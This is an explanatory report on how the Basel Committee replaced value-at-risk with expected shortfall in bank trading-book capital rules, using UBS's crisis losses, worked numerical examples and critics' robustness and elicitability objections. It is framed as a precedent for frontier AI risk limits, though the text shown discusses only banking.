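# Banking regulation's move from value-at-risk to expected shortfall as a precedent for AI risk limits

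## What value-at-risk and expected shortfall measure, and how banks' trading was limited before 2008

Value-at-risk and expected shortfall are two ways of estimating how much a bank might lose by trading. International regulators based their limits on value-at-risk in 1996, and after the 2008 financial crisis they decided to replace it with expected shortfall. The change is relevant to limits for frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) because both kinds of limit have to cap rare, very large losses, and both rely on loss estimates made by the firms they limit.

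### What a capital requirement does

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, mostly from depositors and bondholders, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called its capital. A bank with assets worth 100 might have 92 of debt and 8 of capital. If the assets lose 5 in value, capital falls to 3. The shareholders bear the whole loss, and the bank can still repay its debt. If the assets instead lose 10, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. A capital requirement sets a minimum level of capital, which rises with the riskiness of the assets.

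Capital is a source of funding, and a bank can lend it or trade with it like any other money. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon for the Bank of England, therefore calls it misleading to speak of banks "holding" capital or setting it aside, as people often do. The Bank of England's own page for the general public, *What is capital?*, says that banks "set aside a percentage of these assets as capital". A capital requirement costs a bank money because shareholders generally expect a higher return than lenders do.

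Farag and colleagues also separate a bank's expected losses from its unexpected ones. A lender that expects five loans in every hundred to fail can charge for this in the interest rate. Capital is meant to absorb losses beyond the expected ones, which are much harder to forecast.

A capital requirement makes a bank hold enough capital to cover losses up to a point. The bank may take any trading position, however dangerous, if it has the capital to match. If it falls short, the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application of market risk* requires the national authority to ensure that the bank takes "immediate measures" to correct this. The bank can raise more capital or reduce its risk. Farag and colleagues write that the intention "is not to stop banks taking risk", and the British regulator accepts that some banks will fail.

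The Volcker rule, which the United States adopted after the crisis, "generally prohibits" banks from trading for their own profit, according to the Federal Reserve's *Volcker Rule* page. Scott (2010), a law professor, told the Senate's banking committee that the proposed rule was "significantly more aggressive" than a rival plan to limit the same trading through capital and liquidity requirements. A capital requirement allows the trading but makes it more expensive and ensures that money is available to cover losses, which assumes that money can make up for them.

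### The trading book and the Basel Committee

The limits apply to a bank's trading book, the assets it holds in order to trade them. The definition long in force, given in the Basel Committee's *Boundary between the banking book and the trading book*, covered positions that the bank meant to resell soon or hoped to profit from through short-term price movements or arbitrage, and positions that hedged these. The bank's own intention therefore decided much of what counted. Everything else, such as a mortgage the bank means to keep until it is repaid, belongs to the banking book.

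Banks account for the two books differently. They generally carry loans at cost, less an allowance for borrowers who have trouble repaying, but they value the trading book at current market prices. A fall in prices therefore reduces capital immediately, even if the bank sells nothing. Regulators use the term "market risk" for the risk of loss from movements in market prices.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors founded in 1975, writes the international standards for both books. It usually meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions "do not have legal force", but members commit to writing the standards into their own countries' rules by an agreed date. The standards are minimums, so a country may set stricter rules. If a country is late or departs from the text, the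 Committee can do little beyond reviewing and reporting it.

### The 1996 rule

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio will not exceed, with a stated probability, over a stated period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is 10 million, the bank expects to lose more than 10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year.

The Committee did not begin there. In April 1993 it proposed a standardised approach: a fixed formula of the regulator's, into which every bank would feed its positions. Banks asked to use their own statistical models instead, and in 1995 the Committee agreed to offer these internal models as an alternative, subject to the supervisor's approval. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the final terms. A bank using its own model had to calculate VaR every day, at the 99%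 confidence level, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days, from at least one year of past data. Its capital requirement was then the higher of two figures:

- the previous day's VaR;
- three times the average daily VaR of the preceding sixty business days.

Within those terms, banks could choose how to calculate VaR. In one common method, historical simulation, a bank works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each day of the past year, given that day's price changes. A year gives about 250 results, and the second or third worst is the one-day 99% VaR. To get a ten-day VaR, a bank could multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16, instead of simulating ten-day losses. A steady one-day VaR of 10 therefore gave a ten-day VaR of about 32 and a capital requirement of about 95. The sixty-day average normally set the requirement; the previous day's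 VaR did so only if it was more than three times that average.

Banks disliked the multiplier of three, and some told the Basel Committee that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Committee answered that the multiplier was needed to turn a daily VaR into a capital cushion against losses that build up over a long bad period, and to allow for the models' known weaknesses. Market prices have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves happen more often than the bell curve predicts. Volatility can change abruptly, which makes past data misleading. Models cannot properly capture exceptional events. Many also use simplified methods to value complicated instruments, and leave out trading within the day.

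This candid list shows that regulators already understood in 1996 much of what became clear in the crisis, but it doesn't explain why the multiplier should be three. The Committee concluded that three was "appropriate and reasonable" and published no derivation in its overview. *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), the Federal Register notice in which US regulators adopted the rule, reports that many commenters wanted a minimum multiplier of one, and that most of these thought the regulators had not adequately explained anything higher. Their complaint about the reasoning was fair, but their proposal would have removed the only part of the formula that allowed for losses worse than VaR.

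The multiplier could also rise, to a maximum of four, if a bank's losses exceeded its forecasts too often.

The length of the data window mattered as much. The Basel Committee noted that a short window could produce a very low measure of risk after a long calm spell in the markets, while a long window would make the measure slow to respond when conditions changed. It had asked banks about calculating VaR twice, once from recent data and once from a longer history. Most of the American commenters who addressed the question thought this would add unnecessary cost. The Committee decided that the costs generally outweighed the benefits and kept the single window with its one-year minimum, though it returned to a version of the idea after 2008.

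From January 1998, US regulators required every institution with significant market risk to calculate its general market risk with its own VaR model, and did not offer the standardised approach as an alternative. Banks that expected the rule to apply to them had asked for this, saying they intended to use only internal models. Supervisors examined the models, required a risk-control unit independent of the traders, and checked that each bank used the same model to manage its business, so that it could not keep a separate one that showed regulators less risk.

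### Definitions of the two measures

Write L for the loss over the period, counting gains as negative losses, and c for the confidence level. Then:

VaR(c) = the smallest loss ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ c

Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile of the loss distribution, marking the point where the worst cases begin. In *Expected Shortfall*, an early mathematical case for the newer measure, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) describe VaR as the *minimum* loss in the worst 1% of cases. They found it strange that finance should ask about this minimum more often than anything else about risk. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines VaR as a measure of the "worst expected loss" at a given confidence level. A casual reader could easily take this to mean the worst loss that might happen, but VaR is closer to the smallest of the bad losses.

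Expected shortfall (ES) is the answer to the more natural question of how much the bank loses on average in those worst cases:

ES(c) = 1/(1 − c) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from c to 1

The integral adds up every quantile from the confidence level to the end of the distribution, and the fraction in front turns the sum into an average. In a sample of 1,000 past or simulated daily results, the 99% VaR is the tenth-worst loss, and the 97.5% ES is the average of the 25 worst.

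Those two confidence levels matter for banks because the Committee later replaced a 99% VaR with a 97.5% ES. If losses follow the bell curve, the two measures are nearly equal despite the lower confidence level. The 99% VaR lies 2.33 standard deviations from the average, and the 97.5% ES lies 2.34. The measures differ more when the tail has some other shape.

### Two books with the same value-at-risk

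Two hypothetical trading books each lose nothing on 97.5% of days and lose 10 on another 1.5%. They differ only on the remaining 1%.

| | First book | Second book |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 97.5% of days | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on 1.5% of days | 10 | 10 |
| Loss on 1% of days | 12 | 200 |
| 99% VaR | 10 | 10 |
| 97.5% ES | 10.8 | 86 |

Both books have exactly a 99% chance of losing 10 or less, so the 99% VaR of both is 10. The ES here is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, which is (1.5 × 10 + 1 × 12) / 2.5 = 10.8 for the first book and (1.5 × 10 + 1 × 200) / 2.5 = 86 for the second. Acerbi and Tasche had such cases in mind when they wrote that it takes little imagination to invent portfolios with the same VaR and dramatically different risk.

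Under the 1996 rule, with the square-root shortcut, each book needs capital of about 95. That would cover the first book's losses even if it had its worst day seven times in a row. The second book would lose more than twice that amount on a single bad day, and it has two or three such days a year.

The shortcut causes part of this failure. Over ten independent trading days, the second book has nearly a 10% chance of at least one loss of 200, and a bank that calculated ten-day losses directly would find a 99% VaR of 210. But the direct calculation would still miss the disaster if it struck on fewer than one day in a thousand.

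Besides ignoring the tail, VaR can jump when the probability of a large loss changes slightly. If the second book in the example lost 200 on 1.1% of days instead of 1%, and 10 on 1.4%, its one-day VaR would rise from 10 to 200, while its ES would rise from 86 to 93.6. Raising the confidence level from 99% to 99.1% in the original example has the same effect on VaR. A large loss has no effect on VaR until it is likely enough to cross the threshold, at which point VaR reflects its full size. ES changes smoothly with the confidence level, a property that Acerbi and Tasche single out as one VaR lacks.

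They also warn against calculating ES by averaging all losses at least as large as VaR. This shortcut gives the right answer for smooth distributions but not for the second book at the 99% level. There it averages all losses of 10 or more, which occur on 2.5% of days, and gives 86. The worst 1% of days all bring a loss of 200, so the true 99% ES is 200. The integral above is correct in both cases because it always averages over exactly the stated share of outcomes.

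The example assumes the size and frequency of the disaster are known, but a real bank has to estimate them, often from a record in which nothing like it has happened. If the bank's model put the loss at 50 instead of 200, the second book's ES would be 26, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

### Basel 2.5

From mid-2007, most banks' trading losses were well above the minimum capital that the 1996 rule had required. The Basel Committee first responded in July 2009 with a package known as Basel 2.5, which banks had to comply with by the end of 2011. The Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011) gives the amended text.

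Its main change for internal models was a second VaR figure, the stressed VaR. The bank takes today's portfolio and runs the same 99%, ten-day calculation, but with data from a continuous twelve-month period of severe financial stress that is relevant to what it owns. The Committee suggested 2007–2008 as suitable for many portfolios, and the supervisor had to approve the choice. The bank then added the two results together:

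capital = max(VaR yesterday, m₁ × average VaR) + max(latest stressed VaR, m₂ × average stressed VaR)

The averages run over sixty business days as before, and each multiplier is at least three. If a bank's ten-day VaR stayed at 10 on last year's data and at 25 on data from the crisis, its requirement at the minimum multipliers rose from 30 to 105. The second term also made the total steadier, because the stressed figure did not depend on how quiet the past year had been. A long calm could still lower the first figure, as the Committee had foreseen in 1996.

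Basel 2.5 added capital charges for risks that the VaR models had largely missed. Banks with approval to model the risks of individual securities now needed capital against the chance that a bond issuer would default or be downgraded. The Basel Committee did not trust banks' models for most securitised products (securities made by bundling loans together), so it imposed fixed charges on those products. The Committee expected average trading-book requirements to increase by two to three times their previous level, according to its impact study as reported by the trade publication DerivSource. That estimate left out one specialised class of credit trading, and the increases differed widely between banks.

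Yet both terms of the new formula were still 99% quantiles. For the two books above, the stressed figure helps only if the year of stress makes the loss of 200 more frequent than one day in a hundred. Otherwise, neither figure distinguishes the books. Basel 2.5 changed the data used in the measure and the amount of capital required. In *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements* (2012), which announced its next proposals, the Basel Committee acknowledged that the package had "largely built on the existing regulatory definitions and framework". The Committee had begun a more thorough review alongside this stopgap, and in May 2012 it proposed replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall.

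## The Basel Committee's case for replacing value-at-risk

In early 2010, a working group of economists from central banks and supervisors surveyed the academic research on risk measurement for the Basel Committee. The Committee then proposed expected shortfall in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), added draft rules in a second paper of the same name (2013), and adopted the new framework in January 2016. It listed its reasons most plainly in its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), written when it revised the framework.

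### Losses in 2007 and 2008

The losses at the Swiss bank UBS are well documented because its regulator investigated them and published the findings. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports that UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, largely on securities backed by American mortgages. About half, $21.7 billion, came from "super senior" slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools mortgage-backed and similar securities and divides the pool into slices. The lower slices absorb losses first and the super senior slice absorbs them last, so rating agencies gave it their top grade, AAA. The super senior slices paid too little to attract many outside investors, so UBS kept much of what it created. It had about $50 billion of them in its trading book just before the crisis.

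The write-down on them was therefore more than two-fifths of the amount held. The Commission does not say how much capital backed the positions, but it says that the bank's VaR model, in line with international practice, required "only a small amount". Losses continued after the period the Commission studied. UBS's *Annual Report 2008* records a net loss of 20.9 billion Swiss francs for that year, mainly from trading in bonds and related products.

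Banks also compare each day's result with that day's VaR and call a day with a loss above VaR an exception. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, lists the exception counts five banks reported for the third quarter of 2007. The last column below assumes 63 trading days.

| Bank | Confidence level | Exceptions reported | Exceptions expected |
|---|---|---|---|
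| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | about 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | about 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | about 3 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| UBS | 99% | 16 | fewer than 1 |

Those 16 were UBS's first exceptions since 1998. An accurate 99% VaR would have produced around twenty over that period, so the bank's forecasts had apparently been too high for most of a decade before they became far too low. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, counts 29 exceptions at UBS in 2007, against an expected two or three, and considers this decisive evidence of a flawed system. However many exceptions a bank had, the 1996 rule raised its capital multiplier from three to at most four, an increase of a third.

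Lehman's losses exceeded its value-at-risk threshold as often as expected under a sound model, yet the bank went bankrupt a year later. The number of these exceptions measures how often losses pass the threshold, but not how large they are or whether the bank can keep borrowing.

High counts of losses past the VaR threshold are also weak evidence for expected shortfall, because a model that underestimates how often those losses occur will probably get expected shortfall wrong too. The Committee needed separate arguments against VaR, and it had some that would hold even if every bank's model were accurate.

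### Losses beyond the threshold

The first of these is that VaR ignores the size of the worst losses. The Basel Committee wrote that both VaR and stressed VaR "fundamentally ignored losses that had less than a 1% probability of occurring". The two trading books in the previous section showed how much loss this can hide.

The 2010 working group explained why regulators should care more than banks do about losses beyond VaR. Duellmann, Aramonte, Durand and colleagues (2011), in *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book*, observe that regulators or deposit insurers may have to pay for these losses. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in, so once their money is gone, the size of any further loss matters only to those who have to cover it. VaR therefore leaves out the losses that capital regulation is most concerned with.

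The second charge, which follows from the first, is that a bank can earn money by taking on large, unlikely losses if they need no capital. For example, a bank might sell protection against an event with a 0.5% chance of happening, collecting a premium of 1 and paying out 100 if the event occurs. In 99.5% of cases the bank keeps the premium, so its 99% VaR is −1, a gain. If it sells ten times as much, it earns ten times the premium and could lose 990, yet its VaR falls to −10. The 99% ES rises from 49 to 490, in proportion to the amount sold, so a bank that has to hold capital against ES needs more capital for each additional contract.

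The Basel Committee said value-at-risk created "perverse incentives" to hold positions that look safe in normal conditions. The super senior slices were one example. They brought in a small, steady income while house prices rose and lost heavily when prices fell, and Jorion compares owning them to selling insurance against a market crash.

Theory partly supports the charge that VaR encourages risk-taking. Duellmann and colleagues cite a 2001 model by Basak and Shapiro in which investors who manage their risk by VaR often take larger risky positions than other investors and lose more when losses occur. But they also cite a 2010 paper by Wylie, Zhang and Siu in which traders who hedge to minimise ES can still end up with extremely risky positions, so ES weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

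UBS's managers do not seem to have exploited the rule on purpose. They thought the positions were safe, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that they knowingly took incalculable risks for the sake of bonuses. The rule could still have encouraged them to keep buying, because a desk that believes its holdings are safe, and needs little capital to keep them, has no reason to stop.

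### Subadditivity

A more mathematical objection concerns what happens when a bank adds its risks together. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed in 1999 that any sensible measure of risk should obey four rules, and they called a measure that does so "coherent". VaR obeys three of them. If every loss doubles, the measure doubles. If one portfolio never loses less than another, its measured risk is at least as high. Adding a certain loss of 5 raises the measure by 5. The fourth rule is subadditivity, which says that a combined risk should never measure more than the sum of its parts:

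R(L₁ + L₂) ≤ R(L₁) + R(L₂)

VaR can break this rule, for example with two independent loans that each have a 0.8% chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing.

Each loan alone has a 99.2% chance of no loss, so its 99% VaR is 0. The chance that neither loan fails is 0.992 × 0.992, or about 98.4%. This is below 99%, so the pair's 99% VaR is 100.

ES is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. With one loan, that 1% includes the 0.8% of cases in which the loan fails and 0.2% in which it does not, so ES is 80. With both loans, there is a 0.0064% chance that both fail, which costs a total of 200. In the rest of the worst 1%, one loan fails and costs 100, so ES is about 100.6.

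| | Each loan alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 99% ES | 80 | 160 | 100.6 |

ES gives the bank credit for spreading its money over two independent loans. VaR penalises it for doing so.

Expected shortfall satisfies all four rules, but the shortcut of averaging all losses at least as large as VaR can break the fourth. The shortcut gives 0.8 for each loan but 100.4 for the pair. Duellmann and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Acerbi and Tasche for the correction that makes the shortcut match true expected shortfall.

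A failure of subadditivity creates practical problems for regulators, which Duellmann and colleagues draw from a 2005 textbook by McNeil and co-authors. A bank could lower its capital requirement by splitting itself into subsidiaries. With one of the loans in each, it would need no capital for either. Limits on individual trading desks would also become unreliable. A bank that wants to keep its total risk below 100 can normally give two desks limits of 50 each. With VaR, both desks could stay within their limits while the bank as a whole exceeded its own.

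The loan example depends on losses that jump from nothing to 100, but VaR can also fail to be subadditive with ordinary market prices. It is subadditive if returns follow the bell curve. Duellmann and colleagues also report a proof that VaR becomes subadditive at a high enough confidence level, as long as the average loss is finite, but that level may be too high to use. Other research they review finds that 99% VaR can fail to be subadditive when tails are only moderately fat, and that returns on British share indices have much fatter tails. They conclude that the conditions that would guarantee subadditivity generally do not hold for market risk.

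This shows that the failure can happen with realistic portfolios, but not how much capital banks avoided because of it. The Basel Committee's 2019 note does not mention subadditivity in its list of VaR's weaknesses, which begins with the incentive to take on tail risk.

### Calm data

In its 2013 paper, the Basel Committee also criticized the data and the time horizon that the 1996 rule let banks use. Both criticisms would apply equally to expected shortfall calculated in the same way.

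Most banks estimated VaR from the recent past, and the years before the crisis were unusually quiet. Jorion estimates that the daily volatility of the S&P 500 averaged only 0.7% between 2004 and 2006. For a bank with unchanged holdings, VaR is roughly proportional to volatility, so quiet markets allowed banks to hold larger positions with the same capital. Many entered 2007 with a lot of borrowed money. From the middle of that year, models that averaged over the past twelve months were slow to reflect rising volatility, and losses exceeded VaR much more often.

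Capital requirements then rose as the turbulent days entered the data. A bank that had just lost capital needed more of it when investors were least willing to provide it. The alternative was to sell assets. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further, volatility increases and every bank's VaR rises again. Economists call a rule "procyclical" when it amplifies booms and busts in this way, and Duellmann and colleagues found that several studies criticised VaR-based requirements on these grounds.

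The Committee chose to base the capital requirement permanently on a period of severe stress. Capital would then be high before a crisis, when banks can raise it more easily, and would change less when the crisis came. Jorion recommends models that react faster to volatility as one answer to changing markets. Such a model would have had fewer exceptions in 2007, but it would also have raised requirements faster in the middle of a crisis.

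Basel 2.5 had already done part of this by adding stressed VaR to ordinary VaR. In its 2013 paper, the Basel Committee wrote that using both "may be unnecessarily duplicative" and proposed a single ES figure based on stressed conditions.

### The ten-day assumption

The 1996 rule measured losses over ten trading days, on the assumption that a bank could sell or hedge any position within that time. During the crisis, banks often could not, and they kept losing money on those positions.

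The UBS department that managed the bank's spare cash had put some of it into AAA-rated securities backed by mortgages, car loans and other debts, expecting to be able to sell them within a month at an acceptable price. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission reports that this expectation proved unrealistic and that the bank lost $1.99 billion on what was supposed to be its liquidity reserve. The CDO desk was just as confident that it could sell or hedge its $50 billion of super senior slices at short notice.

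A bank that could sell its assets quickly if it were the only seller may find no buyers if other banks need to sell the same assets at the same time. The Basel Committee therefore decided to set the selling periods itself instead of accepting each bank's estimate. Its 2013 draft sorted sources of risk into five groups, with periods ranging from ten trading days to 250, or about a year. Under the square-root shortcut, a period 25 times as long makes the measured loss five times as large. This is only a rough guide, since Duellmann and colleagues note that many studies have found the shortcut inaccurate.

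For some positions, then, the choice of selling period could affect capital far more than the choice between VaR and ES.

### The package

Expected shortfall was part of a much larger set of changes. The table lists the main changes described in the Committee's papers of 2013, 2016 and 2019, along with the problems they were meant to solve.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| VaR ignored the size of losses beyond the threshold | Expected shortfall at 97.5% |
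| Calm data made requirements too low | Estimates based on a period of severe stress |
| Banks could not sell everything in ten days | Longer selling periods for less liquid risks |
| Some risks had too few observed prices to model | A separate requirement for non-modellable risk factors |
| Ten days was too short to capture defaults | A separate requirement for default risk |
| Models misjudged securitised products | The standardised approach only |
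| Benefits of diversification vanished in the crisis | Limits on how far models may count them |
| Supervisors could not easily withdraw approval from poor models | Approval and testing of each trading desk |
| The standardised approach was too crude to fall back on | A more detailed formula, which every bank must calculate |
| Banks could move assets between books to save capital | Stricter rules on what belongs in the trading book |

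The Basel Committee meant desk-level approval and the new standardised approach to work together. Before the crisis, a supervisor who distrusted a bank's model could in principle make the bank use the standardised approach. But this could raise a large trading bank's capital requirement so steeply that, as the Committee admitted, supervisors might have no "credible option" of withdrawing approval, the main sanction against a poor model. Under the new framework, a supervisor could withdraw approval from one desk and leave the others alone, and that desk would move to a formula that produced a more reasonable capital requirement.

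The Committee's 2013 draft still used VaR for default risk, at the 99.9% level over one year, to match the treatment of ordinary loans. At that level, each of the two loans above has a VaR of 100, and so does the pair, so the anomaly disappears. It returns if each loan's chance of failure is 0.08% instead of 0.8%. The Committee had moved the threshold for default losses much further out, but VaR still did not account for losses beyond it.

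In its press release on the final rules, the Basel Committee (2016) estimated that they would raise market risk capital requirements by 22% at the median bank and by 40% on a weighted average. Both figures are for the whole package, and the release includes no separate estimate for the move to ES.

### Failures that expected shortfall would not have prevented

Duellmann and colleagues point out that comparing risk measures does not test whether the estimated loss distribution behind them is correct. Several of the most costly mistakes of the financial crisis were errors in estimating that distribution.

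UBS's model treated super senior slices as ordinary AAA corporate bonds. The two behave very differently, as Jorion explains, because a super senior slice can lose value quickly once losses have used up the layers beneath it. The data could not show this, because house prices had risen throughout the period they covered. UBS regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", so they did not appear in its key internal risk reports, and most of its businesses had no limit on the face value of such holdings. Because the model included no large loss on these positions, ES would have understated their risk nearly as much as VaR did.

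Stressed data would not have helped much beforehand either. A bank looking in 2006 for the worst year in the history of these securities would not have found a bad one. UBS also ran stress tests, but the Swiss Federal Banking Commission reports that the bank had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

Hedges caused similar trouble. Many banks owned a corporate bond together with a contract that would pay out if the issuer defaulted. Their models often linked both to the same source of risk, so gains on one appeared to cancel losses on the other. In 2008 the two prices moved apart and the supposedly hedged positions lost money. UBS had also bought protection from specialist insurers without accounting for how a collapse in CDO values would weaken the insurers as well. Subadditivity does not prevent these errors, because it concerns the sum of two losses that the bank has already described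 correctly. Duellmann and colleagues warn that two positions held together can be riskier than the losses on each held alone would suggest.

Other failures had little to do with measurement. Some of UBS's competitors began to reduce their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, while UBS kept adding to its own until mid-2007. UBS's analysts had published research that could have alerted managers to the worsening mortgage market, although the analysts did not foresee losses on AAA securities. The insurer AIG, which was outside the Basel rules, said until 2007 that it had $15 billion more capital than its internal model required. According to Jorion, it later needed a $170 billion rescue.

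The reform most relevant to the largest single source of UBS's losses was the decision to stop banks from using their own models for securitised products, and Basel 2.5 had already made most of that change before the Committee proposed ES. The 2013 paper also suggested a cruder safeguard, which would have compared the capital required for each desk with a measure of the desk's size that did not depend on a model. A desk with too little capital for its size would have lost the use of its model or faced an extra charge. Such a test might have flagged $50 billion of securities with almost no capital behind them. The Committee did not list the test among the key features of the framework it adopted in 2016.

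## The critics' case against expected shortfall

### The unknown tail

The main critics of expected shortfall (ES) accept that large losses beyond the value-at-risk (VaR) threshold matter, but they doubt that banks know enough about those losses for an average of them to mean much. In a 2012 essay, David Rowe, a specialist in bank risk management, argued that nobody knows the probabilities of extreme events, so a bank that needs a figure for them fits a standard curve to its ordinary losses and uses the end of the curve to estimate the extremes. The resulting ES is a fairly stable multiple of VaR and adds little information.

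The algebra supports him. Suppose a bank assumes that its losses follow a curve of known shape centred on zero, so that it only has to estimate the curve's width, σ. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, show that both measures then take the same form:

VaR = a × σ  and  ES = b × σ

The constants a and b depend only on the chosen curve and the confidence levels, so the bank fixes the ratio of ES to VaR before looking at any losses. A curve with fatter tails has a higher ratio, but the bank still has to choose that curve or estimate its shape from the losses it has seen.

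Rowe also complains that refining the statistics draws attention away from studying crisis scenarios, which relies on people's judgement about what could go wrong and how much the bank would lose. UBS's experience only partly supports this, because its stress tests failed as well as its statistics. Some critics would rely on models even less. *Basel Committee’s Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (Ross, 2013) summarises a commentary that proposes judging banks' capital by accounting instead of financial modelling.

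The argument about curves has less force against historical simulation, which uses past price changes directly. *Hull and White on the pros and cons of expected shortfall* reports that almost all banks came to calculate VaR this way. ES can then move separately from VaR, because it averages the worst losses in the sample. But the worst 2.5% of a year of 250 trading days contains only about six losses, so the estimate depends heavily on each of them.

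### One added loss

Cont and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, supplied by the French bank Société Générale. The 99% VaR was $8.887 million and the 99% ES was $9.291 million. They then added one more observation and recalculated both. The table shows their method applied to added losses of four sizes, using the two published figures.

| Added loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
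|---|---|---|
| None | $8.9 million | $9.3 million |
| $10 million | at most $9.3 million | $9.4 million |
| $20 million | at most $9.3 million | $10.4 million |
| $50 million | at most $9.3 million | $13.4 million |
| $100 million | at most $9.3 million | $18.4 million |

Adding one loss can move VaR only to the next loss in the ranking, however large the added loss is. ES here averages about ten losses, so each extra million dollars in the added loss raises it by about $100,000. With 250 observations at the 97.5% level, the increase would be about $160,000.

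Cont and colleagues call an estimator robust if a small change in the distribution of losses causes only a small change in its estimates. They prove that no risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles can be subadditive, as ES is and VaR is not, and also have a robust historical estimator. Such a measure is subadditive only if the weights never fall as losses get worse, but its historical estimator is robust only if the weights drop to zero before the very worst losses. They conclude that an estimator without robustness "is of little use in practice", even if the measure behind it is coherent.

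This robustness result is a weaker objection to ES than it sounds. VaR is robust when a bank takes it directly from past losses, but not when the bank fits a bell curve to them. The curve's width depends on the square of each loss, so one extreme observation can move both VaR and ES without limit. Cont and colleagues suggest a robust alternative to ES that leaves out the most extreme quantiles. They note that if it leaves out less than one observation's share of the sample, it is indistinguishable from ordinary historical ES. A measure can therefore pass the formal test of robustness without being any more stable on a bank's actual data.

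The estimation method can also improve. Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, agree that changing one data point can badly distort the usual estimate, but they propose another estimator that stays accurate even if someone maliciously alters a small share of the data.

A simpler objection is that ES is hard to estimate. Hull and White cite a 2002 study by Yamai and Yoshiba, which found that estimates of ES and VaR are about equally accurate when losses follow a bell curve, but that VaR estimates are more accurate when the tails are fat. Capital based on ES may therefore be less stable, although the lower confidence level of 97.5% should help somewhat.

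Hull and White found another source of noise in the Committee's draft rules, which recommended simulating losses over overlapping time periods. For a risk with a selling period of 120 days, the first simulated loss would use the price change from day 0 to day 120, the second from day 1 to day 121, and so on. One day with an extreme price change could then affect 120 of the 250 simulated losses.

### Median shortfall

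Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, propose keeping the Committee's aim but changing the average. Their median shortfall is the median loss in the worst cases, where ES is the mean. Half of the worst 2.5% of cases is 1.25%, so the 97.5% median shortfall equals the 98.75% VaR. In general:

median shortfall(c) = VaR((1 + c)/2)

A regulator who accepted their argument could keep VaR and raise the confidence level.

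One of their grounds is that median shortfall is elicitable, meaning that some scoring rule gives the correct forecast the best average score. Squared error does this for the mean, for example, and absolute error does it for the median. No such rule exists for ES on its own, which Kou and Peng consider a serious handicap in checking ES forecasts. They prove that, among risk measures that satisfy five axioms drawn largely from the economics of choice under uncertainty, only VaR (and so median shortfall) and the mean are elicitable.

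The critics' other objection concerns robustness. Kou and Peng fitted two models to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1980 to 2012, and used each to forecast one-day losses on a portfolio worth $1 million. The models differed only in whether daily shocks followed a bell curve or a curve with fatter tails.

| | Bell curve | Fatter tails | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% ES | $20,586 | $22,690 | 10.2% |
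| 97.5% median shortfall | $19,715 | $20,826 | 5.6% |
| 98% median shortfall | $20,483 | $22,011 | 7.5% |

At the 97.5% level, the dollar increase in ES was 89% larger than the increase in median shortfall, but median shortfall also started lower. The 98% median shortfall starts at nearly the same amount as the 97.5% ES, and the increase in ES was only 38% larger than the increase in that measure. The remaining difference is not necessarily a fault. If the tails really are fat, ES rises more because it captures more of the additional risk.

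Median shortfall can fail to distinguish the two trading books described earlier, which differ only on the worst 1% of days, when one loses 12 and the other 200. At the 97.5% level, it is 10 for both. Raising the level to 99% separates them, at 12 and 200, but the measure would still miss the loss of 200 if it occurred on fewer than one day in 200. Any higher level would also miss a loss that was rare enough.

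Kou and Peng reply that ES also misses information about the tail. If the loss in the tail is normally 10, with a one-in-ten chance of 110, the average is 20. The average is also 20 if the loss is normally 10, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,010. ES cannot distinguish these tails, and the difference might matter a great deal to a regulator. Yet ES requires capital of 20 in both cases, while median shortfall requires only 10, so the two measures don't fail in quite the same way.

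Median shortfall is a form of VaR, so it is not subadditive either. Kou and Peng think this matters little. They dispute the intuition that a merger never creates extra risk, pointing to Bank of America's 2008 merger with Merrill Lynch. They also cite research showing that diversification does not help when tails are extremely fat.

### Replies to the critics

The most direct reply is that a measure of extreme losses should respond to them. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, write that large values in finance and insurance are "not outliers or measurement errors, but facts". They prefer a test of robustness that focuses on small measurement errors, which expected shortfall passes.

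This addresses the worry about bad data better than the worry about scarce data. A real loss can still produce a misleading estimate. If a one-year sample includes an event that happens once in fifty years, historical simulation treats it as if it happened every year. The regulator may want this for a capital requirement deliberately based on a year of stress.

Emmer and colleagues add that a bank running 100,000 simulations would have 1,000 results to calculate a 99% ES from. Having this many results reduces the random error in the simulation, but it does not answer Rowe's objection, because all 1,000 come from the bank's own assumptions about the tail.

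Another reply uses a different definition of robustness. In *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) consider firms that choose their positions with the risk measure in mind. They find that in many simple cases, VaR generally leads to choices that are not robust, while ES generally leads to robust ones.

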